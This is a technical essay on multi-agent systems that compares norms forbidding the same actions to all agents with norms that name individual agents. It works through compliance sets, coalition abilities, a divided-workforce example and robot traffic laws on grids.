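# Anonymous and non-anonymous norms in multi-agent systems: what rules that name agents can express

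## Norms, names and compliance: the basic definitions

A multi-agent system is a group of robots, programs or other decision-makers that act in one environment, where each one's actions can help or hinder the others. A norm, also called a social law or a normative system, is a rule that forbids certain actions in certain situations to keep agents from getting in each other's way. The standard example is a traffic rule. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) imagined mobile robots on marked paths, each built by a different programmer. If every robot keeps to the right, no two collide head-on, and they don't need a central controller or have to negotiate each time they meet.

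An anonymous norm, such as keeping right, forbids the same thing to everyone. A non-anonymous norm can forbid different actions to different named agents, as when robot 1 must stay out of the loading bay and robot 2 out of the corridor. In *Big, but not unruly*, Pedersen, Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak (2014) drew this distinction and held that non-anonymous norms can secure outcomes that anonymous norms cannot, particularly when only part of the population obeys. Their example, a workforce that has to divide itself between two tasks, takes some arithmetic, so the definitions here use a simpler one with two agents and two doors.

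### The system

Researchers in this field usually describe a system as a concurrent game structure. Knobbout and Dastani (2012), in *Reasoning under Compliance Assumptions in Normative Multiagent Systems*, list its parts: a fixed number of agents, a set of states, a record of which facts hold in each state, a non-empty set of actions available to each agent in each state, and a transition function that gives the next state from the current state and one action per agent. The agents act simultaneously, and the same actions in the same state always lead to the same next state.

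Suppose agents 1 and 2 stand in a hall with a left door and a right door. Each can go left or right, and the objective is for them to end up behind different doors. Two of the four joint choices meet this objective. Suppose also that the states record only how many agents went through each door, so swapping the two agents' actions leads to the same next state.

Pedersen and colleagues call a system anonymous when every agent has the same available actions in each state and no such swap changes the next state. The next state then depends only on how many agents take each action. A profile is a list of those numbers. If the left door is listed first, the profiles for the hall are (2,0), (1,1) and (0,2), and the objective is (1,1).

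Shoham and Tennenholtz made a weaker assumption, which they called homogeneity, that all agents have the same set of states and the same actions, or "have the same hardware". Such agents can still differ in what their actions do. For example, if two agents can each press a button or wait, but only agent 1's button works the lamp, the system is not anonymous because it matters which agent presses.

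### The norm

Formally, a norm is a function that takes a state and an agent and returns the set of actions that the agent must not take in that state. It must leave each agent at least one permitted action in every state, since an agent with none could not obey it. A norm is anonymous if its output depends only on the state.

Papers formalize this in different ways. Shoham and Tennenholtz give each action a condition under which no agent may take it, so their laws cannot name agents. They described an "egalitarian society" and added that their results did not depend on this assumption. In their model each agent has its own state, so one law can impose different prohibitions on two robots in different places, and position can partly substitute for a name. Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026), in *I Would If I Could*, remove actions from named agents in all states that satisfy a given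 formula, and cancel the removal for any agent that would be left with no available action. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009), in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, let one agent move at a time, label each transition with the agent that causes it, and define a norm as a set of forbidden transitions. Knobbout and Dastani also apply norms to coalitions, which lets them forbid two trains from entering a tunnel together.

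Shoham and Tennenholtz, like Pedersen and colleagues, have a designer set the constraints before the system runs. Galimullin and colleagues have a wider aim and model agents that gain and lose actions over time, so that the agents can adapt during execution. In both approaches, the constraints are not the obligations of deontic logic, the logic of "ought" and "may". Deontic logicians study, for instance, what someone ought to do after breaking an obligation, and Pigozzi and van der Torre begin their overview, *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, with this problem. Pedersen and colleagues deliberately leave obligations and institutions out of their model.

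The two vocabularies are connected, though, because forbidding every action but one amounts to an obligation to take that one. *On the Logic of Normative Systems*, by Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues, presents a logic that builds on this connection. It starts from a standard logic of time and replaces the operator "on all paths" with "obligatory in the context of" a particular normative system.

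### Two agents, two doors

An anonymous norm for the hall can forbid nothing, forbid the left door, or forbid the right door. (Forbidding both would leave no permitted action.) If it forbids nothing, both agents may go left. If it forbids one door, both must use the other, so they cannot separate. Therefore, no anonymous norm guarantees that the agents separate.

Norms that name agents can solve this problem. If a norm forbids left to agent 1 and right to agent 2, each agent has one permitted action, so the only permitted profile is (1,1). There are nine possible norms for the hall, with three options for each agent. Only this norm and its mirror image guarantee the objective through obedience alone.

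The same reasoning applies beyond the door example. An anonymous norm must permit some action, and any action permitted to one agent is permitted to all, so all the agents may take that action together. If the objective rules out every case in which all agents act alike, compliance with an anonymous norm cannot by itself guarantee the objective. The argument requires the agents to share a list of actions, but it does not require the system to be anonymous.

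### Who obeys

So far both agents have obeyed. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* also assumed obedience. According to *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026), unconditional obedience then became a basic assumption of the field, and how to relax it became an urgent problem. Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026) still assume that every agent obeys in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, which extends social laws to settings with random outcomes. Van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge dropped the assumption in *social laws anti social behaviour* and asked what agents can achieve when only some of them keep the law. Ågotnes and colleagues mention three reasons why an agent might not comply. A lost message may keep the agent from learning of the rule, the agent may rationally decide that the rule is not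 in its interest, or it may be irrational, for which their example is a computer virus.

This work models partial obedience by restricting the norm to a compliance set, the set of agents assumed to obey. These agents follow every prohibition the norm places on them. The restriction removes the prohibitions on all other agents, who may do anything.

Ågotnes and colleagues distinguish the agents a norm addresses from the agents who can be relied on to obey it. They do not simply address the norm to the reliable agents, because obedience by those agents alone is the worst case for compliance, and the outcome may be better if others obey too. It may also be worse. Under the norm "nobody may go left", if only agent 1 obeys, agent 1 goes right and agent 2 can complete the separation by going left. If agent 2 also obeys, both go right and separation is impossible. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore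 count a coalition as sufficient only if its compliance secures the objective regardless of who else complies.

### "Can ensure" and "if C complies"

The expression "coalition C can ensure an outcome" recurs in this literature. It comes from Alternating-time Temporal Logic (ATL), a logic for reasoning about what groups of agents can bring about. Knobbout and Dastani explain it as a game. In each round, a protagonist chooses actions for the members of the coalition, and then an antagonist chooses actions for everyone else. The coalition can ensure the outcome if the protagonist has a winning strategy.

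In the hall without any norm, agent 2 has a good reply to whatever agent 1 does, but it cannot ensure separation because the antagonist replies last. Pedersen and colleagues let a strategy depend only on the current state, while Knobbout and Dastani let it depend on everything that has happened so far. The distinction makes no difference for a single step, such as the choice of a door.

A steering coalition is a group of agents who are not bound by the norm and who coordinate their actions. They guarantee an outcome if they have a strategy that brings it about whatever the remaining agents do, as long as the agents in the compliance set obey the norm. The coalition can be empty, in which case the compliance set's obedience must be enough to guarantee the outcome.

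A statement holds "if C complies" when it holds in the system that results from restricting the norm to C. This involves no strategy. Ågotnes and colleagues use a pattern of inference to show how much this differs from ability. If two facts each hold when agent 1 complies, then both hold together when agent 1 complies. The same inference fails for ability. In the doors example, agent 1 can ensure that somebody uses the left door, and can ensure that somebody uses the right door, but cannot ensure both.

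Pedersen and colleagues combine the two expressions, which allows statements such as "if agent 1 complies, agent 2 can ensure that they separate". When one "if C complies" is nested inside another, Ågotnes and colleagues add the inner set of compliers to the outer set, whereas in the 2014 definition the inner set replaces the outer one.

### Three places where names can enter

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the system treats agents alike, whether the norm does, and whether it matters which agents comply. The table shows who can make the agents separate under three norms. The hall is anonymous in every case.

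| Norm | Only agent 1 obeys | Only agent 2 obeys | Both obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left forbidden to both | Agent 2 can ensure it | Agent 1 can ensure it | Impossible |
| Left forbidden to 1, right forbidden to 2 | Agent 2 can ensure it | Agent 1 can ensure it | Guaranteed with nobody steering |
| Left forbidden to 1 only | Agent 2 can ensure it | Neither can alone | Agent 2 can ensure it |

Under the anonymous norm in the top row, the number of obedient agents determines which profiles can occur. If one agent obeys, the possible profiles are (1,1) and (0,2), whichever agent it is. But which agent obeys determines who can still choose between them. In this sense, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, it matters who complies even in an anonymous system. Under the norm that addresses only agent 1, identity matters in a simpler way, since agent 2's obedience changes nothing.

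In the lamp example, a rule that forbids both agents to press is anonymous, but the system is not. Obeying the rule has a different effect for each agent, entirely because of the wiring. If agent 1 obeys, the lamp stays dark whatever agent 2 does, but if only agent 2 obeys, agent 1 can still light it.

When only some agents comply with an anonymous norm, the result is a non-anonymous norm that imposes prohibitions on the compliers and none on the others. But all compliers face the same prohibitions, so such a norm cannot, for example, require two of them to use different doors.

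### Expressive power

Pedersen and colleagues describe the advantage of non-anonymous norms as "increased expressive power". Logicians normally apply that phrase to languages. Galimullin and colleagues define one language as at least as expressive as another if every formula of the second has an equivalent in the first, meaning a formula that is true in exactly the same states of the same systems. They prove that, by this definition, ATL with added operators for granting and revoking actions is strictly more expressive than plain ATL.

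Allowing norms to name agents can change which formulas a norm can make true, but it doesn't change the formulas themselves. For example, "The agents are behind different doors" is the same formula whichever norm is in force. Here, the expressive power of a class of norms is the set of outcomes and abilities that some norm in the class can guarantee in a given system. Anonymous norms are a special case of non-anonymous ones, so allowing names can never reduce expressive power.

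Whether names increase what a norm can achieve depends on the objective and on the compliance set. If the two agents in the hall had to use the same door, the anonymous norm "nobody may go left" would be enough. If only one agent obeys, names add nothing in the hall or in any other system where agents have the same actions available, because an anonymous norm can forbid everyone whatever a norm with names forbids that agent, with the same effect. Names help only when at least two agents obey and the designer needs them to follow different rules.

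## Two tasks and a divided workforce

To show what naming agents adds to a norm, Pedersen and colleagues describe a system of agents that has to perform two tasks. Each agent works on exactly one task, and all choose at the same time. Task 1 succeeds if 80–90% of the agents work on it, and task 2 succeeds if 20–60% do, so a task can fail from having too many workers as well as too few. Pedersen and colleagues present two norms and conclude that one achieves something no anonymous norm can. That conclusion is wrong for the numbers they give, but it would be right if fewer agents steered and more obeyed.

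The number of agents can be any multiple of 10. With 100 workers, every percentage is also a head count, which simplifies the arithmetic. The system is anonymous, so the next state depends only on how many workers choose each task. *Concurrent Game Structures with Roles* (2013), an earlier paper by the same group, illustrates this simplification with sensors that each send a signal or stay silent. If identities count, n sensors have 2^n joint actions, but the number of profiles grows only linearly with n. Likewise, 100 workers can divide themselves between two tasks in about 10^30 ways, but these give only 101 profiles.

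| Workers on task 1 | Workers on task 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0–39 | 61–100 | Neither task succeeds |
| 40–79 | 21–60 | Only task 2 succeeds |
| 80 | 20 | Both succeed |
| 81–90 | 10–19 | Only task 1 succeeds |
| 91–100 | 0–9 | Neither task succeeds |

Only the profile (80,20) completes both tasks. Without a norm, only a coalition of all the workers can ensure it, because a single worker left out can always pick the task that makes the count wrong. Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak (2014) point out in *Playing with Norms* that any two coalitions of the same size in such a system can ensure the same things in the next step.

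### Both tasks at once

Suppose 60 workers coordinate and the other 40 do not. Even if the coalition sees what the 40 have chosen before it moves, it may be unable to complete both tasks. If all 40 go to task 2, at most 60 workers are left for task 1, which may be too few.

Pedersen and colleagues propose a norm that forbids task 2 to 20 of the 40. The other 20 are free workers, who neither obey the norm nor belong to the coalition. If y of the free workers choose task 1, the coalition sends y of its own members to task 2 and the other 60 − y to task 1. Task 1 then has 20 + y + (60 − y) = 80 workers, and task 2 has (20 − y) + y = 20. The norm needs at least 20 obedient workers. With 19, they might be the only outsiders on task 1, and adding the whole coalition would bring the total to only 79.

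This works only if the coalition sees the free workers' choices before choosing its own split. Otherwise its split is fixed while y can be anything from 0 to 20, so it cannot reliably hit 80. Accordingly, the formula in the 2014 paper means that the agents outside the coalition cannot avoid both tasks, which is weaker than the coalition being able to ensure them.

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Dependent Strategies* (Newman, Gerding and colleagues, 2026) makes this difference explicit by adding an order of moves to ATL. Each agent sees the choices of those who come earlier in the order. For any fixed order, either the coalition can force an outcome or the others can prevent it, so "the others cannot avoid it" means the same as "the coalition can ensure it if it moves last". Members of a coalition can also differ in what they see. Here, 40 can commit to task 1 in advance without seeing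 any choices. Each of the other 20 watches one free worker and picks the opposite task, so each pair puts one person on each task.

Pedersen and colleagues also mention a stronger norm, under which all 40 outsiders must perform the same action and the coalition adapts. This works only if the action is task 1, because the coalition can then send 40 members to task 1 and 20 to task 2 without seeing anything. If the action is task 2, the coalition's 60 members cannot make up the 80 that task 1 needs, which is the obstacle the norm was meant to remove.

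### Selective obedience in place of names

The designer can replace the non-anonymous norm that forbids 20 particular workers from doing task 2 with an anonymous norm that forbids everyone from doing it, provided that the same 20 workers are the only ones who obey. The two norms are the same function when restricted to those 20 workers, and neither restricts what anyone else does, so every outcome and every ability is the same under both.

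This substitution works for any norm and any compliance set, provided the norm forbids the same actions to everyone in the set. The designer can then drop the names and announce the prohibition to all agents, because the compliance set already determines which agents it restricts.

Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak say that norms "reintroduce individuality" to a system that treats agents alike, and in this example an anonymous norm is enough to do it. The norm gives coalitions of the same size different abilities, although neither it nor the system names any worker. A coalition of 60 with none of the obedient workers can complete both tasks by moving last. A coalition of 60 that includes all 20 obedient workers cannot, because the 40 workers outside it are all free and may all choose task 2.

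The two versions differ when more workers obey than the designer expected. The norm with names restricts only the 20, so obedience by anyone else changes nothing. In the terms of Ågotnes and colleagues, the 20 are a sufficient coalition. Under "nobody may work on task 2", obedience by the free workers is harmless, and so is obedience by up to 40 coalition members, since they can be the ones committed to task 1. If 41 members obey and all the free workers choose task 1, at least 20 + 20 + 41 = 81 workers are on task 1, and the two tasks cannot both succeed. If all 100 workers obey, they all go to task 1 and both tasks fail.

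A designer who relies on selective obedience therefore has to know which agents will obey and which will disobey. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* gives autonomous vehicles and distributed robot teams as examples of systems where the level of compliance varies. In such systems, the designer may know neither.

### Choosing which task succeeds

The claim that names add expressive power depends on a different objective. Pedersen and colleagues want the coalition of 60 to be able to choose which task succeeds, whatever the remaining agents do. This time the coalition must act without seeing the others' choices.

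Their norm bars 20 of the outsiders from task 2 and another 10 from task 1, which leaves 10 free to choose either. If the coalition sends all 60 members to task 1, that task has 80 to 90 workers, depending on what the free workers choose. If it sends 30 members to each task, task 2 has 40 to 50. Either way, the chosen task succeeds. Pedersen and colleagues then say it is easy to see that "no anonymous norm can achieve this" if only 30% of the agents comply.

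But one can, so the claim fails as stated. Suppose the same 30 workers obey the norm "nobody may work on task 2", so all of them work on task 1. To secure task 1, the coalition sends 50 members there and 10 to task 2. Task 1 then has 80 workers, or 90 if all the free ones join. To secure task 2, the coalition sends 30 members to each task, which gives task 2 between 30 and 40 workers.

The other anonymous norms fail. If the 30 workers may not work on task 1, at most 70 people can. If the norm forbids nothing, 40 workers are unpredictable, but the range from 80 to 90 allows for only 10.

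That last number is why the ten workers whom the original norm sends to task 2 matter. The coalition needs to be able to predict what they will do, but it doesn't need their labour on task 2, which takes only 20 people when the coalition has 60. Any arrangement that fixes the behaviour of all 30 obedient workers and puts at least 20 of them on task 1 will do. Pedersen and colleagues put exactly 20 there, and the anonymous norm puts all 30.

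The claim also fails on two other possible readings. "Choose" might mean that the chosen task succeeds and the other fails, but the norm with names does not guarantee that either. Task 1 succeeds alone only if the number of workers on it is between 81 and 90, and the ten free workers can give that number eleven different values, one more than the range allows. The paper's formula, moreover, requires only that the coalition can ensure each task. The claim could also mean that the designer cannot predict which 30 workers will obey. But if all the workers named in the norm disobey, it has no effect, and there are again 40 unpredictable workers outside the coalition.

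### A case that needs names

With the same tasks and objective, suppose 80 workers obey, 10 steer, and 10 are free. A norm that names agents forbids 70 of the obedient workers from doing task 2 and the other 10 from doing task 1. The coalition then sends all its members to whichever task it wants. The table shows how many workers are on the task the coalition is trying to secure, under this norm and under each anonymous one.

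| Norm that the 80 obey | Coalition tries to secure task 1 | Coalition tries to secure task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may work on task 2 | 80–90, secured | 10–20, not secured |
| Nobody may work on task 1 | At most 20, impossible | At least 80, impossible |
| Nothing forbidden | 10–100, not secured | 10–100, not secured |
| 70 may not work on task 2, and 10 may not work on task 1 | 80–90, secured | 20–30, secured |

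In the first row, the coalition secures task 1 by sending all its members to task 2, because the 80 obedient workers are already enough for task 1. It can't secure task 2, because even with the whole coalition there, the task succeeds only if every free worker happens to join. No other split of the coalition changes any of the failures in the table. For example, when nothing is forbidden, 90 workers are unpredictable, which is too many for the coalition to secure either task.

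The numbers 80, 10 and 10 are not a lucky find, and a short calculation gives all the cases in which names matter for this objective. Let c workers obey, s steer and f be free, so that c + s + f = 100. Suppose the norm puts k of the obedient workers on task 1 and the other c − k on task 2. Task 1 can absorb at most 10 unpredictable workers, so f cannot exceed 10. The coalition must also be able to reach each task's minimum without help from the free workers:

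- for task 1, k + s ≥ 80
- for task 2, (c − k) + s ≥ 20

Adding these gives c + 2s ≥ 100, which is the same as s ≥ f, so the coalition must be at least as large as the group of free workers.

These conditions are also sufficient. For a coalition of up to 80, the norm can assign 80 − s obedient workers to task 1 and the remaining 20 − f to task 2. If the whole coalition goes to task 1, that task has between 80 and 80 + f workers. If f members go to task 2 and the rest to task 1, task 2 has between 20 and 20 + f.

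If the norm cannot name agents, the coalition needs at least 20 members. Under "nobody may work on task 2", the obedient workers stay off task 2, so the coalition must supply the minimum of 20 itself. The norm is enough if the coalition has at least 20 members and there are at most 10 free workers. The coalition secures task 1 by keeping ten members on task 2 and sending everyone else to task 1, and it secures task 2 by sending 20 members there. The opposite norm, "nobody may work on task 1", requires a coalition of at least 80, and whenever it works, the ban on task 2 works too.

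Names therefore matter when there are at most 10 free workers and the coalition has at least as many members as there are free workers, but fewer than 20. The 2014 paper uses a coalition of 60, which is too large for names to matter.

The two kinds of norm also differ when the objective is to complete both tasks at once. Suppose everyone who does not obey joins the coalition, so nobody is free. With names, the designer can secure both tasks at any level of compliance by assigning up to 80 obedient workers to task 1 and any others to task 2. The coalition then fills the remaining places. Without names, the ban on task 2 works as long as no more than 80 workers obey, and the ban on task 1 works only if no more than 20 do.

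Obeying the ban on task 2 becomes harmful once more than 80 workers do so. If 81 to 90 workers obey, the coalition can still secure task 1 but not task 2. If more than 90 obey, both tasks fail whatever the coalition does.

### What holds for any single step

The workforce example illustrates some general facts about one step of an anonymous system. If every agent obeys and nobody steers them, an anonymous norm can guarantee an outcome exactly when there is an action that produces that outcome if all agents take it.

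The two-doors example gave one half of the proof, since an anonymous norm can never rule out every unanimous action. The other half holds because, if a unanimous action produces the outcome, the designer can forbid every other action.

In the workforce, the unanimous profiles are (100,0) and (0,100), and both tasks fail in each. So with full compliance, an anonymous norm cannot guarantee that either task succeeds. A norm that names workers can guarantee any of the 101 profiles by specifying where each worker goes.

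*A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) describes the same obstacle in the game of matching pennies, where two agents each choose heads or tails and the law has to prevent a match. Shi and Naumov consider only laws that forbid an action to every agent or to none, a restriction they regard as a form of fairness. The only such law that prevents a match forbids both heads and tails, which leaves the agents no permitted action.

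Shi and Naumov consider such situations uncommon, because agents in the real world usually have a default action that avoids trouble. The workforce has no such action, because workers cannot wait and must each join one of the tasks. For cases without a suitable default, Shi and Naumov propose treating the same action as a different action for each agent. The law can then forbid heads to one agent and tails to the other, "at the cost of symmetry". They compare this to traffic lights, which stop traffic in one direction while it moves in the other.

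Their main example already relies on this device. Three factories must each dump a pollutant into a river once every three days, and the fish die if all three dump on the same day. One of their laws bans factory a from dumping on the first day, factory b on the second and factory c on the third. The law only lists forbidden actions, but each action belongs to one factory, so the action labels contain the names. If "dump on the first day" were a single action available to all three factories, the fish would die in exactly the three profiles where every factory chooses the same day, and no anonymous law could save them.

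The unanimity result can also show that names are unnecessary. Galimullin and colleagues describe two robots that carry an oxygen tank between a salon, a balcony and a patient's room. The tank moves only if both robots go the same way. From the salon, moving right leads straight to the patient and moving left leads to the balcony, where the heat is a hazard. Once both robots can move in either direction, Galimullin and colleagues keep the tank off the balcony by removing the action "left" from robot 1 until the tank has reached the patient. But "both go right" is a unanimous action with the same effect, so banning "left" for both robots would also keep the tank off the balcony. It would guarantee delivery too, whereas under the original rule robot 2 can keep pulling left and hold the tank in the salon. The original rule, however, restricts only one robot.

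### Counting what a norm can fix

Now suppose that only c agents obey, that none of them belongs to the steering coalition, and that m actions are available. Forbidding the obedient agents more actions never reduces what the coalition can ensure, because a strategy that works against everything these agents might do also works when they have fewer options. So if some norm gives the coalition the abilities it needs, the designer can tighten that norm until each obedient agent has exactly one permitted action, and the coalition keeps those abilities.

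This tightest kind of norm fixes how many obedient agents take each action. An anonymous norm can do so in only m ways, by permitting just one of the m actions. If it permitted two, the obedient agents might all take one or all take the other, so it would not fix how many take each.

A norm that names agents can produce any distribution of the obedient agents across the actions, because it can assign each one an action separately. Each distribution corresponds to a row of c dots, one per obedient agent, with m − 1 dividers separating the agents on one action from those on the next. The number of ways to place the dividers is the binomial coefficient (c + m − 1 choose m − 1).

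| Obedient agents (c) | Actions (m) | Anonymous norms can fix | Norms with names can fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2 distributions | 9 distributions |
| 8 | 3 | 3 distributions | 45 distributions |
| 80 | 2 | 2 distributions | 81 distributions |

Eight workers and two tasks give nine distributions, one for each number of workers on task 1 from zero to eight. Scaled down to ten workers, the case that needs names has eight obedient workers, one who steers and one who is free. The only distribution that works puts seven of the obedient workers on task 1 and one on task 2, and an anonymous norm cannot fix that distribution.

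For objectives about what such a coalition can ensure, names help exactly when some mixed distribution of the obedient agents' work gives the coalition the required abilities and no unanimous one does. Names can therefore allow more distributions without helping. In the example with 60 steering workers, they allow 31 distributions for the 30 obedient workers instead of two, but one of the two unanimous distributions is already good enough.

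The test also reduces the number of anonymous norms that need checking. With m actions, the designer can permit any non-empty set of them in a given state, which gives 2^m − 1 anonymous norms. Only the m norms that permit a single action need checking. Pedersen and colleagues give a general algorithm for checking a given norm, with or without names, that avoids listing every assignment of workers to actions.

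### Where these facts stop

The count of distributions applies only if the system is anonymous. If it matters which agent takes which action, as with the button that only works for one agent, a distribution no longer determines the result. Norms that name agents can then specify m^c different assignments, which is 256 for eight agents and two actions.

The count and the unanimity result both concern a single step and norms that forbid actions to one agent at a time. Over several steps, an agent's position can partly stand in for its name. A norm that forbids combinations of actions could rule out every profile except (80,20) without naming anyone. Agents who obey an anonymous norm might also choose at random among the permitted actions, which can make a good division of labour likely but does not guarantee one.

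The argument for tightening a norm also holds only if the obedient agents' freedom has no value, which is often false. Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law useful only if every agent can still get from any state in a designated set to any other by a lawful plan that works whatever the other agents do. A law that permits only one action per state can easily rule out such plans.

Even in a single step, a designer may want to guarantee a result while leaving people some choice. Suppose all 100 workers obey and the only objective is that task 2 succeeds. A norm that names workers can forbid 20 of them from doing task 1 and 40 others from doing task 2, and leave the remaining 40 free to choose. Task 2 then has between 20 and 60 workers, which is exactly the range it needs. Lifting any one of the 60 prohibitions would allow the count to fall to 19 or rise to 61. The norm is therefore minimal in roughly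 the sense of *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998), which looks for useful laws that constrain agents as little as possible, so that agents can adapt when their abilities or goals change. This norm doesn't fix any one distribution of workers, so counting only the distributions that a norm can fix would miss it.

Shi and Naumov prove that finding a law with the fewest bans is NP-hard even for one-step games, so no generally fast method is known. They also consider laws that leave the bad outcome possible, as long as someone can always be held responsible for it. In the river example, a single ban is enough to ensure this. If factory a may not dump on the first day, factories b and c each have the safe option of dumping that day. If the fish die on the first day, factory a has broken the law, and if they die on another day, b and c have each passed up a lawful way to prevent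 it.

If the anonymous rule "nobody may dump on the first day" replaces this ban, the result again depends on who obeys. If only factory a obeys, b and c keep their safe option. If all three obey, they must share the other two days, and none of them can make sure that the fish survive.

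## Robots on a grid: position in place of names

The workers in the two-task example all choose from the same situation, so a rule without names cannot distinguish between them. Robots that share a floor are in different places, so a rule can distinguish between them by position. In the first half of their paper, Shoham and Tennenholtz study what a designer can achieve with such rules.

The setting is a grid of n by n points, like the aisles of a supermarket or a warehouse, with m robots on it. At each step, a robot moves to a neighbouring point or stays where it is. A move takes one unit of time and one of energy, except that the first move after a stop takes c units of each, where c is greater than 1. Two robots collide if they are at the same point. From time to time, a robot receives a destination that it must reach but need not stay at. The designer wants a law, which every robot will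 obey, that prevents collisions and ensures that robots can always reach their destinations, preferably soon.

### One fixed route

Traffic Law 1 is for robots that cannot sense each other. It prescribes one closed route through all n² points, and every robot must move one point along it at every step. The route goes up the rightmost column, left along the top row, and then snakes down through the rest of the grid until the bottom row leads back to the rightmost column. (The printed wording needs two exceptions. Taken literally, it sends robots off the grid at the top right corner and at the point just left of the bottom right corner.)

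Each point on the route has only one point before it, so two robots can arrive at the same point only if they were already together. Robots that start at different points therefore never meet, even with a robot at every point. But a robot whose destination is the point just behind it has to take a detour of n² − 1 steps, which is 9,999 on a 100 by 100 grid.

Traffic Law 1 is not anonymous under Pedersen and colleagues' definition, because a state in their model describes the whole system and the law treats robots differently within one state. If robot 1 is partway up the rightmost column and robot 2 is in the top row, the law forbids robot 1 to go left and forbids robot 2 to do anything except go left. The robots' identities don't matter, though, because if the two trade places, they also trade prohibitions. A norm with this property can be called a position rule. Shi and Naumov compared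 traffic lights to giving each agent its own actions. Traffic lights are also position rules, since a red light stops whoever is on that road.

In the general model of Shoham and Tennenholtz's paper, laws depend only on each agent's own state. They are therefore all position rules, if "position" is understood broadly enough to include a robot's orientation or the state of its arm.

If a designer adds names to this model by making a serial number part of each robot's state, no law is useful when the designated states include two different numbers. A useful law must let an agent get from any designated state to any other, and no robot can change its serial number. Shoham and Tennenholtz leave laws that apply to some agents and not others for future work.

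### Numbers and time slots

Robots that can sense their neighbours have more options, one of which is to use names. Each robot gets a unique number and a time slot, and may move only in its own slot, to a free neighbouring point. This non-anonymous norm forbids all robots but one from moving at any given time, so the robots have no ties to break.

Shoham and Tennenholtz reject this solution, partly because robots can block each other, as when two parked robots trap a third in a corner. The solution is also slow, because a trip that would take a lone robot t steps now takes time of order mt, or of order mn for a typical trip across the grid. With ten robots, a trip of 60 steps takes about 600 slots. Every move also follows a stop, so it uses c units of energy instead of one.

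They also object because they want an open system, where people can add and remove robots "without having to reprogram the entire system". A cycle with ten slots has no slot for an eleventh robot, and lengthening the cycle means changing the programs of the other ten.

A designer could avoid the reprogramming by reserving spare numbers. If the cycle has 100 slots for ten robots, newcomers can take the free ones. But each robot then moves only once every 100 slots, so the 60-step trip takes about 6,000 slots, even if no other robot is in the way.

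### One-way roads

Traffic Law 2 does without numbers. It assumes that a robot can detect others one point away, including diagonally, and that the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of n. It works as follows:

1. The designer lays a coarse grid of roads over the fine grid, with blocks of 2m by 2m points between them.
2. Odd-numbered rows of the coarse grid run right and even-numbered ones left. Odd-numbered columns run down and even-numbered ones up.
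3. At a junction, the robot that first reached the point next to it goes first. If two robots arrive together, the one on the column goes first.
4. A robot may turn only k times, where k is a small constant, before it leaves the roads and enters a block.
5. It enters the block at the lower left and drives along the lowest inner row to a point x at the right-hand end. When it reaches x, or finds another robot directly ahead, it stops and waits for 2n + ckm time units.
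6. From x it takes a shortest route of its choice to a point g in the opposite corner, passing its destination on the way. It then follows a fixed path back to the roads, which it joins as if at a junction.
7. Otherwise, a robot may stop only if the robot in front of it has stopped.

Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that robots never collide under this law, and that a robot can reach a destination t steps away in t + 2n + o(n) time units. The o(n) term covers delays that become negligible compared with n as the grid grows. A trip of n steps therefore takes about three times as long as it would if the robot were alone. The 2n comes from the wait in step 5, during which the robot can switch off its engine, so on long trips it uses almost no extra energy. If restarting takes little energy, the designer can drop the wait, and a trip then takes about ct time units.

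The named solution, which uses time slots, can be faster than the roads on short trips. For ten robots on a 100 by 100 grid, ignoring restarts and the smaller delays, a trip of ten steps takes about 100 time units with time slots and up to 210 on the roads. A trip of 60 steps takes about 600 with time slots and up to 260 on the roads. The roads are faster on longer trips, and their advantage grows with the number of robots.

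Different parts of the law decide who goes first in different places:

| Where two robots could meet | What prevents a collision | What a robot must sense |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on on a road | Roads are one-way | Nothing |
| One behind the other | The one in front goes first | The point ahead |
| At a junction, having arrived at different times | First in, first out | The diagonal point, and who came first |
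| At a junction, having arrived together | The column has priority | The diagonal point |
| Between x and g | They are at different distances from g | Nothing |

The one-way roads also make the junction rule work. Shoham and Tennenholtz warn that simple rules such as giving way to the right soon lead to deadlock. If four robots reach a crossing from all four sides at once, each has another on its right, and none may go. With one-way roads, robots can enter a junction only along the row or along the column, so "columns first" always gives exactly one robot priority. Since blocks are 2m points wide, even a queue of all m robots does not reach back to the previous junction.

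Every step between x and g brings a robot one point closer to g. Two robots that left x at different times are therefore always at different distances from g and cannot meet, whichever routes they choose. Their order of departure distinguishes them, so they do not need numbers.

The law gives priority by order of arrival at a junction, but a robot cannot always tell that order. Suppose robot A is waiting on the row while another robot crosses on the column, and robot B follows that robot down the column. When B reaches the junction, it sees A diagonally ahead. If A has only just arrived, B has priority, but if A was already waiting, A does. B cannot tell which because A was out of its range one step earlier, so both may enter the junction. A range of two points would solve the problem, because B would have seen whether A was already there.

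Traffic Law 2 does not fully meet the open-system objection either. Because m determines the size of the blocks and the length of the wait, the designer has to plan for a maximum number of robots. Up to that number, robots can come and go without reprogramming. Unlike spare time slots, the spare capacity adds little overhead as long as the maximum is small compared with n.

One-way aisles also work for much larger fleets in simulation. *TRACS* (Erande and Tiwari, 2026) alternates the directions of warehouse aisles and makes robots queue at the junctions. It planned routes for 1,000 robots in 42.7 seconds, compared with 629.8 seconds for prioritized planning, in which robots plan one after another and each avoids the routes of those before it. A robot's rank in that order serves as a name. The one-way system took 182 time steps instead of 177 to get every robot to its goal, and its detours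 were mainly on trips of fewer than 20 cells. On a larger floor, it could route 5,120 robots within ten minutes of planning, compared with 320 for prioritized planning.

These results support the road layout more than the idea of a social law, because Erande and Tiwari rely on a scheduler to grant each robot its next stretch of aisle. They also had to leave dead-end aisles two-way, since a robot could not both enter and leave a one-way dead end.

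### A circular track

In *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000) study a smaller case, a circular track with n stations and up to n robots. No two robots start at the same station, and each can see two stations in either direction. The goals are the same as on the grid.

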